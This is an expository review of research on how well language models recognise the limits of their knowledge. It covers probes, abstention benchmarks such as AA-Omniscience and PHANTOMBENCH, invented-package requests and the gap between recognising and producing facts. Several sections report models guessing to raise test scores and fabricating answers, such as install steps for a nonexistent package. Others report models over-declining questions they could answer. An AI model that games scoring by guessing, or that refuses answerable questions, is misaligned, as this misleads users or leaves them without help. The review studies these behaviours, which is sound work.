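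In the same study, Brzezinka tested whether familiarity comes in degrees by comparing the familiarity scores of 1,200 real Polish names with the number of views their Wikipedia pages had. In models trained heavily on Polish text, more popular names tended to score higher, with average rank correlations between 0.28 and 0.57. In Gemma-4 and Qwen3, which are not centred on Polish, the correlation never exceeded 0.11. Model size made little difference within Qwen3, but further pretraining on Polish raised the correlation for one 12-billion-weight model from 0.10 to 0.28. Relevant training text seems to matter more than model size for this signal.

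### From "do I know this?" to "how much do I know?"

Popularity is only a rough guide to how much a model knows. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, tried to measure this knowledge directly. They gave models a subject's name in a neutral sentence, such as "This document describes Napoleon", and recorded the network's activity at the name. They then trained a probe to predict from that activity what share of questions about the subject the model would answer correctly. Their data covered 3,472 subjects, with about five questions each.

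Predicted accuracy correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68 across six models, while Wikipedia page views correlated with it at 0.32 at most. When Gottesman and Geva trained a Llama 2 model further on paragraphs about a subject, its accuracy on that subject rose by 0.16 on average, and the probe's score rose by 0.18. Accuracy on other subjects fell, but their scores hardly changed, apparently because the network still contained facts that the model no longer recalled.

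The probe gives one number per subject, so it can't identify which facts the model lacks. As Gottesman and Geva point out, it might predict that a model will be 55% truthful about Napoleon without showing that the model can't name the military academy he attended. Such partial knowledge is common. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych, 2025) found that the smaller Gemma 2 model could recall some facts but not others for 1,865 of 3,669 names.

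Tamoyan and colleagues therefore trained probes to predict, before the model answered, whether it would recall a particular fact, such as who directed a film. For the smaller Gemma 2 model, the probes were right 82% of the time, against a baseline of 51%. They also compared four sizes of Pythia, a family of base models that differ mainly in size. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale, the probe scored 0.55 for the model with 70 million weights, 0.84 for 1.4 billion and 0.85 for 12 billion. The signal thus emerges somewhere between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights and is only slightly stronger at 12 billion. It also appears early in training, and it is a by-product of learning to predict text, since that is all the models were trained to do.

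The labels make this task easier than it sounds. Roughly, a fact counted as known if the right words were among the model's 500 most likely tokens, and as forgotten if they were in the least likely 30% of its vocabulary. So a fact could count as known even if the model would have answered differently.

In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) used a stricter standard, whether the model's answer was correct. They asked models whether they could answer a question and measured the probability of "yes" before the models produced an answer. For a Phi-3 model with 3.8 billion weights, this probability separated questions it would get right from those it would get wrong with a score of 0.65 on trivia, 0.61 on science and 0.53 on grade-school mathematics. Combining the signal from several layers barely changed the trivia and science scores. The models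 and questions differ from Brzezinka's, but the gap in scores suggests that judging whether one can answer a particular question is much harder than recognising a famous name.

### The diary experiment

Researchers can seldom establish how much a model has learned about a real subject. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, avoided this problem by inventing diarists who each wrote one to eight entries. Every entry was a separate training document with a numbered title, such as "Tom's Diary Entry 3", and one to eight short lines giving details such as the weather or Tom's mood. After training, the researchers asked a model to recall all of a diarist's entries in order, and counted an answer as correct only if it contained exactly the right entries with no errors.

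The experiments used three families of models, OPT, Pythia and Flan-T5, fine-tuned on sets of 1,000 to 64,000 diarists. OPT and Pythia generate text from left to right, like most current language models, while Flan-T5 has one part that reads the input and another that writes the output. The models had between 7 million and about 3 billion weights.

Small OPT and Pythia models trained on 8,000 diarists recalled a seemingly random number of entries, leaving some out or inventing extra ones, while larger models recalled the right number. The size required depended on the model's design and the amount of data. The smallest OPT model improved as the training set grew to 4,000 diarists and then got worse, probably because it had run out of capacity, while the 125-million-weight version kept improving up to 64,000. Flan-T5 recalled random numbers of entries at every size when trained on 8,000 diarists,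 and began to improve only at 783 million weights with its largest training sets.

Models were no less accurate on diarists with eight entries than on those with one, and longer entries contained no more errors, so length did not explain the failures. Accuracy rose considerably when Prato and colleagues merged each person's entries into a single training document, and Flan-T5 became nearly perfect. The models therefore had difficulty combining facts they had learned from separate documents.

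Prato and colleagues also trained the same designs from random starting weights, without any pretraining. With 32,000 diarists, the share of correct answers was:

| Model | Pretrained | Random starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million weights | 92% | 82% |
| Pythia, 70 million weights | 22% | 46% |
| Flan-T5, 77 million weights | 13% | 12% |

The Flan-T5 results are close to what a model would get if it remembered every entry perfectly but stopped at a random point. Such a model would be right one time in eight, or 12.5%, because there were equally many diarists with each number of entries from one to eight.

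### Whether the right number shows awareness

Prato and colleagues conclude that, with enough scale, all the model families show an understanding of how much they know. The result shows more than memorised answers, because the models had seen the test diarists' entries individually but never as complete lists. To stop at the right point, a model had to have retained some information about how many entries belonged to each name.

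But training taught the skill directly, because the researchers put 90% of the recall questions, with their answers, into the training set. Before the test, the models had practised collecting other diarists' entries and then stopping. Larger training sets also included more of these worked examples, from 894 with 1,000 diarists to 57,600 with 64,000, so the benefit of more data may come partly from the extra practice. The improvement with model size is evidence that the skill emerges with scale, but not that it emerges as a by-product. The OPT model that reached 82% without any pretraining on ordinary text strengthens this point.

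A model may also be able to stop correctly without knowing the total. After writing Tom's fifth entry, it only has to register that "Tom's Diary Entry 6" is unfamiliar. It could repeat this check after every entry without ever representing the number five. Prato and colleagues found that models given a question and an entry from the middle of the answer continued with the next one, which fits this step-by-step process but doesn't rule out a stored total. The experiment asked only for the entries. Asking first how many Tom wrote would help separate these explanations.

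The numbered titles also made the task easier, because the highest number attached to a name is also the number of entries. Facts about Napoleon aren't numbered and have no last item. Everyone in the test had at least one entry, so it can't show whether a model that counts Tom's entries correctly would also return nothing for someone who has none. Prato and colleagues caution that the result may not extend to subjects from pretraining, and they did not test whether the heavily fine-tuned models could still do other tasks.

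Even a perfect score on this test would apply only to what the model had learned. If Tom had written a sixth entry that was missing from the training data, the correct answer would still have been to stop at five.

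## Whether larger models are better at declining to answer

Larger models store more facts, but they are not reliably better at declining to answer when they lack the relevant fact. How often a model declines seems to depend more on how its developers trained it than on its size.

Early results looked more hopeful. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023), Yin and colleagues mixed ordinary questions with questions that nobody can answer, such as those scientists haven't settled. Larger models were better at recognising the unanswerable ones. GPT-4 did best of the models, but people did better. However, a model can often identify such a question by its subject alone, without knowing anything about its own limits, because the right reply is the same for every model. A harder test uses questions whose answers some models know and others don't.

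### How AA-Omniscience scores an answer

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a large test of this kind. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Each question asks for a short, exact answer that an expert might know, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models answer from memory, without documents or search, and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

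Another language model grades the replies. For the coal question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it is too imprecise, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model says it isn't certain, the grader marks the question as not attempted. With *c* correct, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* not attempted, the three main measures are:

accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

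net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining leaves the score unchanged. A program that declined every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth among the 36 models in the first round, in November 2025. Only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8.

Scores have since risen a great deal, and in October 2026 the company moved to a harder version, v1.1. It has 3,000 questions, leaving out those that had become too easy, and models scored 2 points lower on it on average at launch (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

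### Two leading models compared

In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, with 68% of questions answered correctly and a net score of 46. The net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones per 100 questions, so Fable gave about 22 wrong answers and declined or got partially right about 10 questions. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 69%, or 22 wrong answers out of the 32 questions it didn't get fully right.

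Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Those two figures are enough to work out the rest. If it got *c* questions right out of 100, it got 0.11 × (100 − *c*) wrong, so

*c* − 0.11 × (100 − *c*) = 54,

which gives about 59 right answers and 4 or 5 wrong ones.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partially right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
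|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 4–5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |

Fable gave the most right answers, 9 more than Carbon, but it also gave about 17 more wrong ones than Carbon. When Fable answered, it was right about three-quarters of the time, compared with 93% for Carbon, so it was much worse at declining to answer when it lacked the fact.

The ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty were half a point instead of a whole one, Fable would score 57 and Carbon 56. Carbon is the better choice for someone who can't check the answers, though someone who checks every answer anyway might reasonably prefer Fable.

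Fable's figures also include some questions that a fallback model handled. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 handled 9% of the questions, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate on the board, at 4%. Its net score was no higher than Fable's, so it can't have answered more than about half the questions correctly. It may have declined some questions it would have got right, as very cautious models do.

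The trend over time has differed between developers. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% on the older questions, or about 40 wrong answers per 100. Carbon gave a ninth as many wrong answers on harder questions, although its accuracy was only slightly higher. At Anthropic, the hallucination rate rose for a time. It was 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that it was 50% for the more capable successor, Opus 5, because that model answered more often when it was unsure.

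### Accuracy and abstention by model size

Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so evidence about size has to come from models whose weights anyone can download. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson and colleagues plotted these models by size and found that accuracy clearly rose with the number of weights, but hallucination rates did not consistently fall. For example, Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, had a higher net score than larger Kimi K2 models because it guessed less.

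Later results are just as uneven. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post that quotes the board's June figures, gives hallucination rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, and 28% for GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion. On a later board, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, two models from the G9v3 family had the second- and third-lowest rates. Those rates were nearly the same, 12% and 13%, although the models' names indicate 3 billion and 39 billion weights.

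The lowest rate on that board, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion weights. A low rate doesn't prove coverage awareness, because a model can achieve it by declining almost every question. The net score only partly corrects for this, since a model that declines every question still scores 0, which is higher than many models score. In Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under 4B active parameters* (2 December 2026), a model with 15 billion weights scored −2, ahead of one with 27 billion at −6 and one with 36 billion at −11.

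### Invented concepts

These comparisons don't separate the effect of size from other differences between developers. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) built a collection of more than 60,000 nonexistent concepts and used two samples of about 1,000 each to compare models of different sizes within two families.

The made-up concepts recombine parts of real ones. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", whose first word joins pieces of "enteric" and "macromolecule". "Battle for Wagner" joins "Battle for" with "Wagner". A program then searched for each result in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text and discarded any that appeared there. Some of the remaining concepts may still exist, but a model is unlikely to have read about them.

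Jung and Gonen asked the models whether each concept exists, what it means, and when and where it arose. A second language model judged whether each reply declined to answer. They counted every other reply as a hallucination, so the rates below are shares of all questions. These rates are simple averages of the results for scientific, medical and legal terms and for named things such as events and places.

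| Model | Asked whether it exists | Asked its meaning, date or place |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | 15% | 23% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 6% | 16% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 4% | 10% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 3% | 8% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 6% | 22% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 11% | 7% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 9% | 26% |

Among Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion weights, the larger ones declined to answer more reliably. But the largest Qwen3 model did almost as badly as the smallest on questions about meaning, date and place, and the larger Llama model did much worse than the smaller one.

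The first column shows that when the question was simply whether the concept exists, the largest models did nearly as well as smaller related models, or slightly better. They mostly went wrong when the wording assumed that the concept existed. This suggests that they had much of the information they needed to decline but didn't use it unless the question raised the issue of existence. Brzezinka found a similar gap in Polish chat models, which registered that a name was unfamiliar but described the person anyway.

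The jump at 32 billion weights may be due to a change in training method at that size rather than to size itself. According to Qwen's technical report, the developers post-trained the Qwen3 models up to 14 billion weights mainly by having them imitate larger models, while the 32-billion model went through the full sequence of post-training, including reinforcement learning.

The smaller Llama model's good result should also be read with caution, because Jung and Gonen found that it was among the models most likely to decline questions about common, real concepts. Part of its advantage over the 70-billion-parameter model may therefore be a general reluctance to answer.

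Differences in training can matter more than differences in size. Among models tested on the whole benchmark, Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights hallucinated on 73% of questions, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion on 7%. Rates also differed between models and specialised versions of them that were no larger. The 4-billion-weight Gemma 3 model hallucinated on 90% of invented medical terms, but on 47% after further training on medical text. A Mistral model specialised in law did worse than the general model it came from, hallucinating on 90% of invented legal terms compared with 64%.

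A reply that declines to answer may still contain errors. Jung and Gonen checked 64 such replies by hand and found that 11 included false information about related subjects.

### Known impossibilities and plausible names

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) separates two kinds of request that a programmer might make by mistake. Some ask for something that theory rules out, such as counting the distinct items in an endless stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory. Others name something plausible that does not exist, usually a package, which is ready-made software that programmers download from a public registry.

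The researchers gave 270 such requests to 17 models with 6.7 billion to 671 billion weights. They defined the hallucination rate as the share of impossible requests for which a model wrote code or made claims with no basis, even if it added a warning.

| Model size | Ruled out by theory | Plausible but nonexistent | Nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion weights | 84% | 88% | 100% |
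| 14–32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.2, treated every invented JavaScript and Rust package as real. Asked about the nonexistent package "dotenv-vault-lite", it gave an installation command, examples, a list of options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models failed on that request. Such errors are dangerous because an attacker can register the invented name, and anyone who then follows the model's instructions will install the attacker's code.

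The table probably overstates the benefit of size. All four small models date from 2023 or 2024, while the five large ones date from 2025 or 2026, so newer training methods may account for much of the improvement. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models are a fairer comparison because they were trained the same way. One has about 20 billion weights and the other about 120 billion, yet both had an overall hallucination rate of 46%. On theory, the larger model's rate was 26% and the smaller's was 30%, a difference of about five requests. On plausible names, the rates were 80% and 79%.

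Size should help more with theory than with package names, because textbooks and articles repeat the same famous impossibility results many times, and a model can apply a general principle to a request it has never seen. No principle shows whether somebody has published a package called "dotenv-vault-lite", just as none shows a person's birthday. Establishing that a name is missing requires a nearly complete list of packages, and that list changes after training ends.

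The results for misspelled names fit this explanation, since a misspelling resembles something the model has seen often. Models fabricated an answer for only 14% of misspelled real packages, compared with 94% of correctly spelled but invented JavaScript ones. Dasu and colleagues recommend checking package names against the registries regardless of model size. A registry is an explicit knowledge store, and one lookup shows whether a package exists, a question on which the largest models usually failed.

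One large model, MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion weights, did considerably better. It hallucinated on 31% of the plausible names overall and on half of the JavaScript and Rust packages. But on 28 of the study's 361 requests, which included ordinary ones, it used its whole output allowance on reasoning and never answered.

The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 solvable requests, so they had room to refuse more often. Better models more often warned of a problem but answered anyway. Among the three with the lowest hallucination rates, 29% of hallucinations came with a warning that the thing might not exist or the task might be impossible, compared with 4% for the two oldest models. The wording of a request also mattered, as models hallucinated on 64% of requests that asked for an example for internal documentation but on 43% of those from someone who said they were learning the language.

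### Whether larger models face harder gaps

Leaderboards may be unfair to large models, because a model that knows more has fewer questions left to miss, and these are likely to be difficult. In a post accompanying the paper by Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI gave the example of a question in Māori. A model that knows no Māori can simply decline, while one that knows a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

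A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose two models are equally good at declining. Both wrongly answer 10% of questions on subjects they have never encountered and 70% of questions on subjects they have partly learned. Out of 100 questions, the small model can answer 20 correctly, has never encountered the subject of 60 and has partly learned the subject of 20. It gives 6 + 14 = 20 wrong answers to the other 80 questions, a hallucination rate of 25%. The large model can answer 70 correctly, has never encountered the subject of 10 and has partly learned the subject of 20. It gives 1 + 14 = 15 wrong answers to the other 30 questions, a rate of 50%. The large model's rate is twice as high, even though it makes fewer mistakes and is equally good at declining.

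A controlled experiment from 2024 supports the idea that the gaps remaining in larger models are harder to detect. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron and colleagues trained models of different sizes from scratch on facts in the form of triples, such as "Napoleon, place of birth, Ajaccio". They knew exactly what was in each model's training data, and counted a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the correct answer was in that data. For a fixed set of facts, larger models and those trained for longer hallucinated less. Getting the rate down to 5% took a model about ten times larger than the size usually recommended for making the best use of computing power. The researchers also trained detectors to spot the hallucinations, and the larger the model, the harder its remaining hallucinations were to detect.

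That experiment concerned facts that the models had seen in training but failed to recall. The two 2026 studies found no dependable gain from size on things absent from the training data. They also partly answer the objection, because every model was given the same invented names and none could have learned the answer from training. But the same name can still be a harder test for a larger model, since a model trained on many real battles may be more likely to treat "Battle for Wagner" as real.

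Question difficulty can't explain all the differences on the leaderboard either. In the first round of AA-Omniscience, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both had an accuracy of 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Both failed to answer the same share of questions correctly, though they may have missed different ones. The objection is a good reason not to conclude from hallucination rates that size makes models worse at declining, but it isn't evidence that size makes them better. Testing that properly requires controlling for accuracy.

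### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of how developers test them. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it, so developers who train and select models for high scores will tend to get models that guess.

The best policy changes once errors have a cost. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *k* points. A model whose answer has probability *q* of being right can expect

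*q* − *k*(1 − *q*)

points from giving it. This is above zero only if *q* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). If wrong answers cost nothing, the model should always guess. If they cost 1 point, as on AA-Omniscience, it should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. A cost of 3 points raises the threshold to 75%, and a cost of 9 raises it to 90%.

Fable and Carbon illustrate the rule. If we assume for simplicity that Fable did as well as Carbon on the questions Carbon answered, its remaining 27 or so answers would include about 9 right and 17 wrong, a success rate of around 35%, well below the 50% threshold. These answers would account for the 8 points by which Fable trailed. On a test without penalties, they would have put it 9 points ahead.

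Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state how confident a model should be before it answers. The AA-Omniscience instructions say only that declining is better than being wrong, so models have to guess the threshold. A model that declined whenever it was less than 90% sure would be following the instructions sensibly, but it would miss points it could have earned by answering when it was 70% sure. A poor net score can therefore result from a badly chosen threshold as well as from poor awareness of what the model knows.

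The explanation also gives no reason to expect models to decline to answer more often as they grow, because the same incentives still reward a larger model for guessing. It does imply that changing the reward should change the behaviour of a model of any size.

### Training a small model to decline

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, from December 2025, tested this prediction with a Qwen3 model of 4 billion weights. The researchers trained it on mathematics problems with rewards that are highest when the probability the model outputs matches its true chance of being right. These rewards depended on whether answers were correct, whereas Liu and colleagues mainly rewarded agreement with the model's own repeated answers.

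A simple reward of this type is highest on average when the model's stated confidence matches its chance of being right. If the model states confidence *q*, it gains *q* − *q*²/2 for a right answer and loses *q*²/2 for a wrong one. A model with a 60% chance of being right then gets 0.6*q* − *q*²/2 on average. It gets 0.10 if it states 100% confidence and 0.18, the maximum, if it states 60%. A user or a program can then set a confidence threshold below which the model withholds its answer, without retraining the model for each level of risk.

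On hard mathematics problems, declining to answer improved the trained model's ratio of right to wrong answers more than it improved GPT-5's. On factual questions, which were not part of this training, the model's calibration error was similar to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models at the time, although it answered far fewer questions correctly.

This strongly supports the view that incentives matter more than size, since a small model changed its behaviour without gaining weights or facts. The transfer from mathematics to factual questions also suggests that the model learned something more general than which mathematics problems are hard.

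However, matching a much larger model's calibration is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that knows almost nothing can be well calibrated by always stating low confidence. To be useful, a model that knows half the answers has to distinguish those from the rest. Training can correct a small model's overconfidence, but how many questions it can answer correctly still depends on what it has learned or can look up.

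## Why models can recognise facts they cannot produce

Whether a model lacks a fact depends partly on how someone asks for it. A model may fail to name a country's capital and still answer correctly when asked whether a particular city is the capital. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) calls this difference the factual generation-verification gap.

Davidson and colleagues distinguish the gap between recognising and producing facts from the gap in computation. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku grid with a few simple rules, but filling it in may take a long search. No such rules settle whether Paris is the capital of France, so a model has to draw on the same memory to check the answer as to produce it. If facts are still easier to recognise, the reason must lie in how the network stores and uses them. Davidson and colleagues suggest this may be because a yes-or-no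 judgement is a choice between a few tokens, whereas producing an answer means choosing a whole sequence from the full vocabulary.

### Measuring the gap

Their formulas describe a user who either asks for a fact or proposes an answer. If *α* is the share of proposed answers that are wrong, then

*U*G = average probability of producing the correct answer

*U*V = (1 − *α*) × average probability of accepting the correct answer + *α* × average probability of rejecting a wrong one

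*U*V′ = *U*V − max(*α*, 1 − *α*).

The last line removes the credit a model would get for always giving the more common verdict. If one proposal in ten is wrong, a model that replies "correct" every time has a *U*V of 0.9 and a *U*V′ of 0. Half the proposals in the experiments were wrong, so guessing gives a *U*V of 0.5. The result also depends on how plausible the wrong answers are, since "banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London" is.

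### Learning, forgetting and updating a fact

Davidson and colleagues used invented facts, as Prato and colleagues did with their diarists. There were 25 facts in each of six categories, including medicine and politics. One fact was that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. Each appeared in ten differently worded sentences. The researchers trained eight models on these sentences, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. The models had 3 billion to 14 billion weights. The training text contained no questions. After each pass through it, the researchers asked the models to produce the answers and to judge whether proposed answers were right.

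In every family, at both sizes, models learned to verify answers before they learned to produce them. Partway through training, a model could judge proposed answers well above chance while producing almost none of them itself. This gap usually closed with more training, and closed faster in larger models, but the smaller Phi-4 model still had one at the end. The training loss could fall steadily throughout, so developers could not tell from it when the gap opened or closed.

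The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed. Their ability to verify them declined more slowly and then levelled off. It remained higher in larger models and in those that had been trained on the invented facts for longer.

Some of this recognition may reflect familiarity with the names rather than knowledge of the fact. The wrong proposals linked an invented name to a real one, for example Hoibalbali to malaria. A model could judge correctly by recognising that "Hoibalbali" and "Axzazari" came from the same batch of strange words, without having learned that one cures the other. A harder test would pair Hoibalbali with a different invented disease from the training set.

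Finally, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer in every training sentence and continued training. The models switched to producing the new answer and almost never produced the old one. When asked to verify each answer, however, they confirmed both, which the researchers call a "multi-verse" state. The new sentences hadn't ruled out the old answer, and some facts allow both, since a disease can have two cures. But if the fact is who holds an office, a model in this state will agree with a user whose information is out of date. Developers who test an update only by asking for the answer won't notice the problem. News reports create the same conditions because they usually announce what is now true without listing the earlier statements that have become false.

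### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in leading models of early 2026, using public records from 2002 to 2024. They expected training text to cover closing values of the S&P 500 share index most, NBA basketball scores less, and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers very little. They created wrong proposals by changing the numbers, for instance moving an index value up or down by as much as 2%.

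GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash could neither produce nor verify the facts with the least coverage. With more coverage, they verified facts better than they produced them, and with the most coverage they did both well. They did both well for share prices from the earliest years, but never fully reached that level for lottery numbers.

NBA scores from around 2013 fall in the middle. GPT 5.4 produced 50% of them, accepted 80% of the correct scores and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score and Alice is right. If they ask the model to judge both scores, it will accept only Alice's in 0.80 × 0.88 = 70% of cases and only Bob's in 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4%. In the rest, it will accept both or neither. Asking the model to judge both scores is much more useful than asking it for the score directly.

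The averages are less impressive, because guesses on a yes-or-no test are right about half the time. A model that recognised only the facts it can produce and guessed on all the others would judge *U*G + (1 − *U*G)/2 of the proposals correctly. The last column below applies this formula to the study's results, which are averages over the three subjects.

| Model | Produced | Judged correctly | Expected if it guessed on the rest |
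|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 68% |

On average, these models show no sign of recognising more facts than they can produce. GPT 5.4 does seem to do so for the 2013 basketball scores, where it judged 84% of proposals correctly and the formula predicts 75%, but weaker results elsewhere must cancel this out. The excess may also come partly from incomplete knowledge. When a false score reverses the winner, a model that remembers only who won can reject it.

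How well a model produces facts also depends on its size. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked them against databases. For 16 models, they fitted the formula

quality = σ(*a* log *P* + *b* log *S* + *c*),

where *P* is the number of weights, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Size and coverage together explained 60% of the variation in quality. In the Llama family, ten times as many weights raised the score by about 0.22, while ten times as much literature raised it by about 0.08 across families. The study measured only production, so it can't show whether recognition requires less of either.

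Davidson and colleagues also looked for the multi-verse state in the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly song chart. Models were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than one that had held the same position a week earlier or later. The effect faded as the gap grew to about five weeks. But Gemini 3 Flash confused the correct song with songs from the following weeks about as often as with songs from the preceding ones, which looks more like uncertainty about dates than an old answer persisting after an update.

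### Stored facts that models fail to recall

When a model can't produce an answer, the fact may be missing from its weights, or it may be stored there but the model can't recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Google researchers (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tried to distinguish these cases by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

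They first tested whether a model had encoded each fact. They gave it the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact, typically about 100 words, and asked it either to complete the sentence or to answer a question about the fact. The fact counted as encoded if most of the model's gradable responses to either task were right. The test for whether the model knew the fact was stricter, because it had to do equally well on four questions without the passage. For example, two questions were about where Oasis first played, and two were about which band first played at the Boardwalk.

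Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning first, they failed to recall 26 to 34%, and even with reasoning they failed on 11 to 12%. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled, but no more than about 20% of those that were not encoded. This suggests reasoning mainly helped models retrieve stored facts, since the questions did not require several steps of deduction.

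The two tests exaggerate the gap between encoding and recall, because a fact needs one success out of two to count as encoded but four out of four to count as known. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each task, 99% of facts would count as encoded but only 66% as known, even though all the tasks were equally hard. Results for the same fact are not independent, so the distortion is smaller than this, but the headline figures still don't measure the size of a recall problem.

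Comparisons that apply the same test to different facts are more convincing. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from popular Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from unpopular pages. Of the encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and only 63.3% of the unpopular ones. GPT-5 recalled 83% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text and 74% when it reversed that order. Different wordings of the same question made no significant difference.

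With multiple-choice answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the link in both directions but couldn't always use it. A simpler possibility is that the choices turn a reversed question back into a direct one. If "Oasis" is among them, the model can start from the band and recall the club, which is the order it learned. This would also explain why recognition can be easier than production in general, since a proposed answer gives the model a second starting point. A database indexed on both columns avoids this problem because the same record can be looked up from either the band or the club.

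### Answers that never come up

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found facts that models could recognise but almost never produced. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions and added the correct answer if it was missing. They then measured how often each of several scoring methods ranked a correct answer above a wrong one.

When asked which company makes the Volvo B58 bus, Gemma 2 never answered "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, yet a probe that read the model's internal activity ranked that correct answer above all four wrong ones. The test paired each of two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each wrong answer, and the probe ranked the correct answer higher in all eight pairs. Ranking answers by the probability that the model would produce them got only three pairs right, mainly because "Volvo Buses" ranked below all four wrong answers.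 Asking the model whether each answer was true, the P(True) method of Kadavath and colleagues, got five pairs right.

Averaged over three models, the probe measured 40% more knowledge than the best method based on the models' output probabilities. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had never produced it. The researchers trained the probe on other questions, so this success depends on both the model and the probe. But P(True), which needs no probe, also beat the probability of producing an answer in every comparison.

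Many failures seem to happen at the start of an answer. People who have a word on the tip of their tongue can often finish it once they hear its first sound. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens. Random first tokens lowered accuracy.

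The first token is also a hint that a model might use to guess. To control for this, the researchers compared correct and incorrect openings that suggested the same type of answer and that the model had rated equally likely. Models continued the correct openings more confidently. However, models rarely produced these openings without help, because they assigned higher probability to other, wrong ones.

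Post-training can help models produce some of these answers. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, given without written reasoning. They removed every test question about a fact in the training set, so the models could not learn the answers during training. Accuracy still rose by an average of about 27% relative to its starting level. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, it rose from 30% to 46% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and from 35% to 50% for Qwen2.5 with 72 billion. After training, one or two attempts often did as well as 16 or 32 had before. The original models could usually produce the same facts within 256 attempts, so the training had mostly made rare correct answers common. It brought no meaningful gain on SimpleQA, a harder test on which the models had answered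 only about 4 or 5% of questions correctly.

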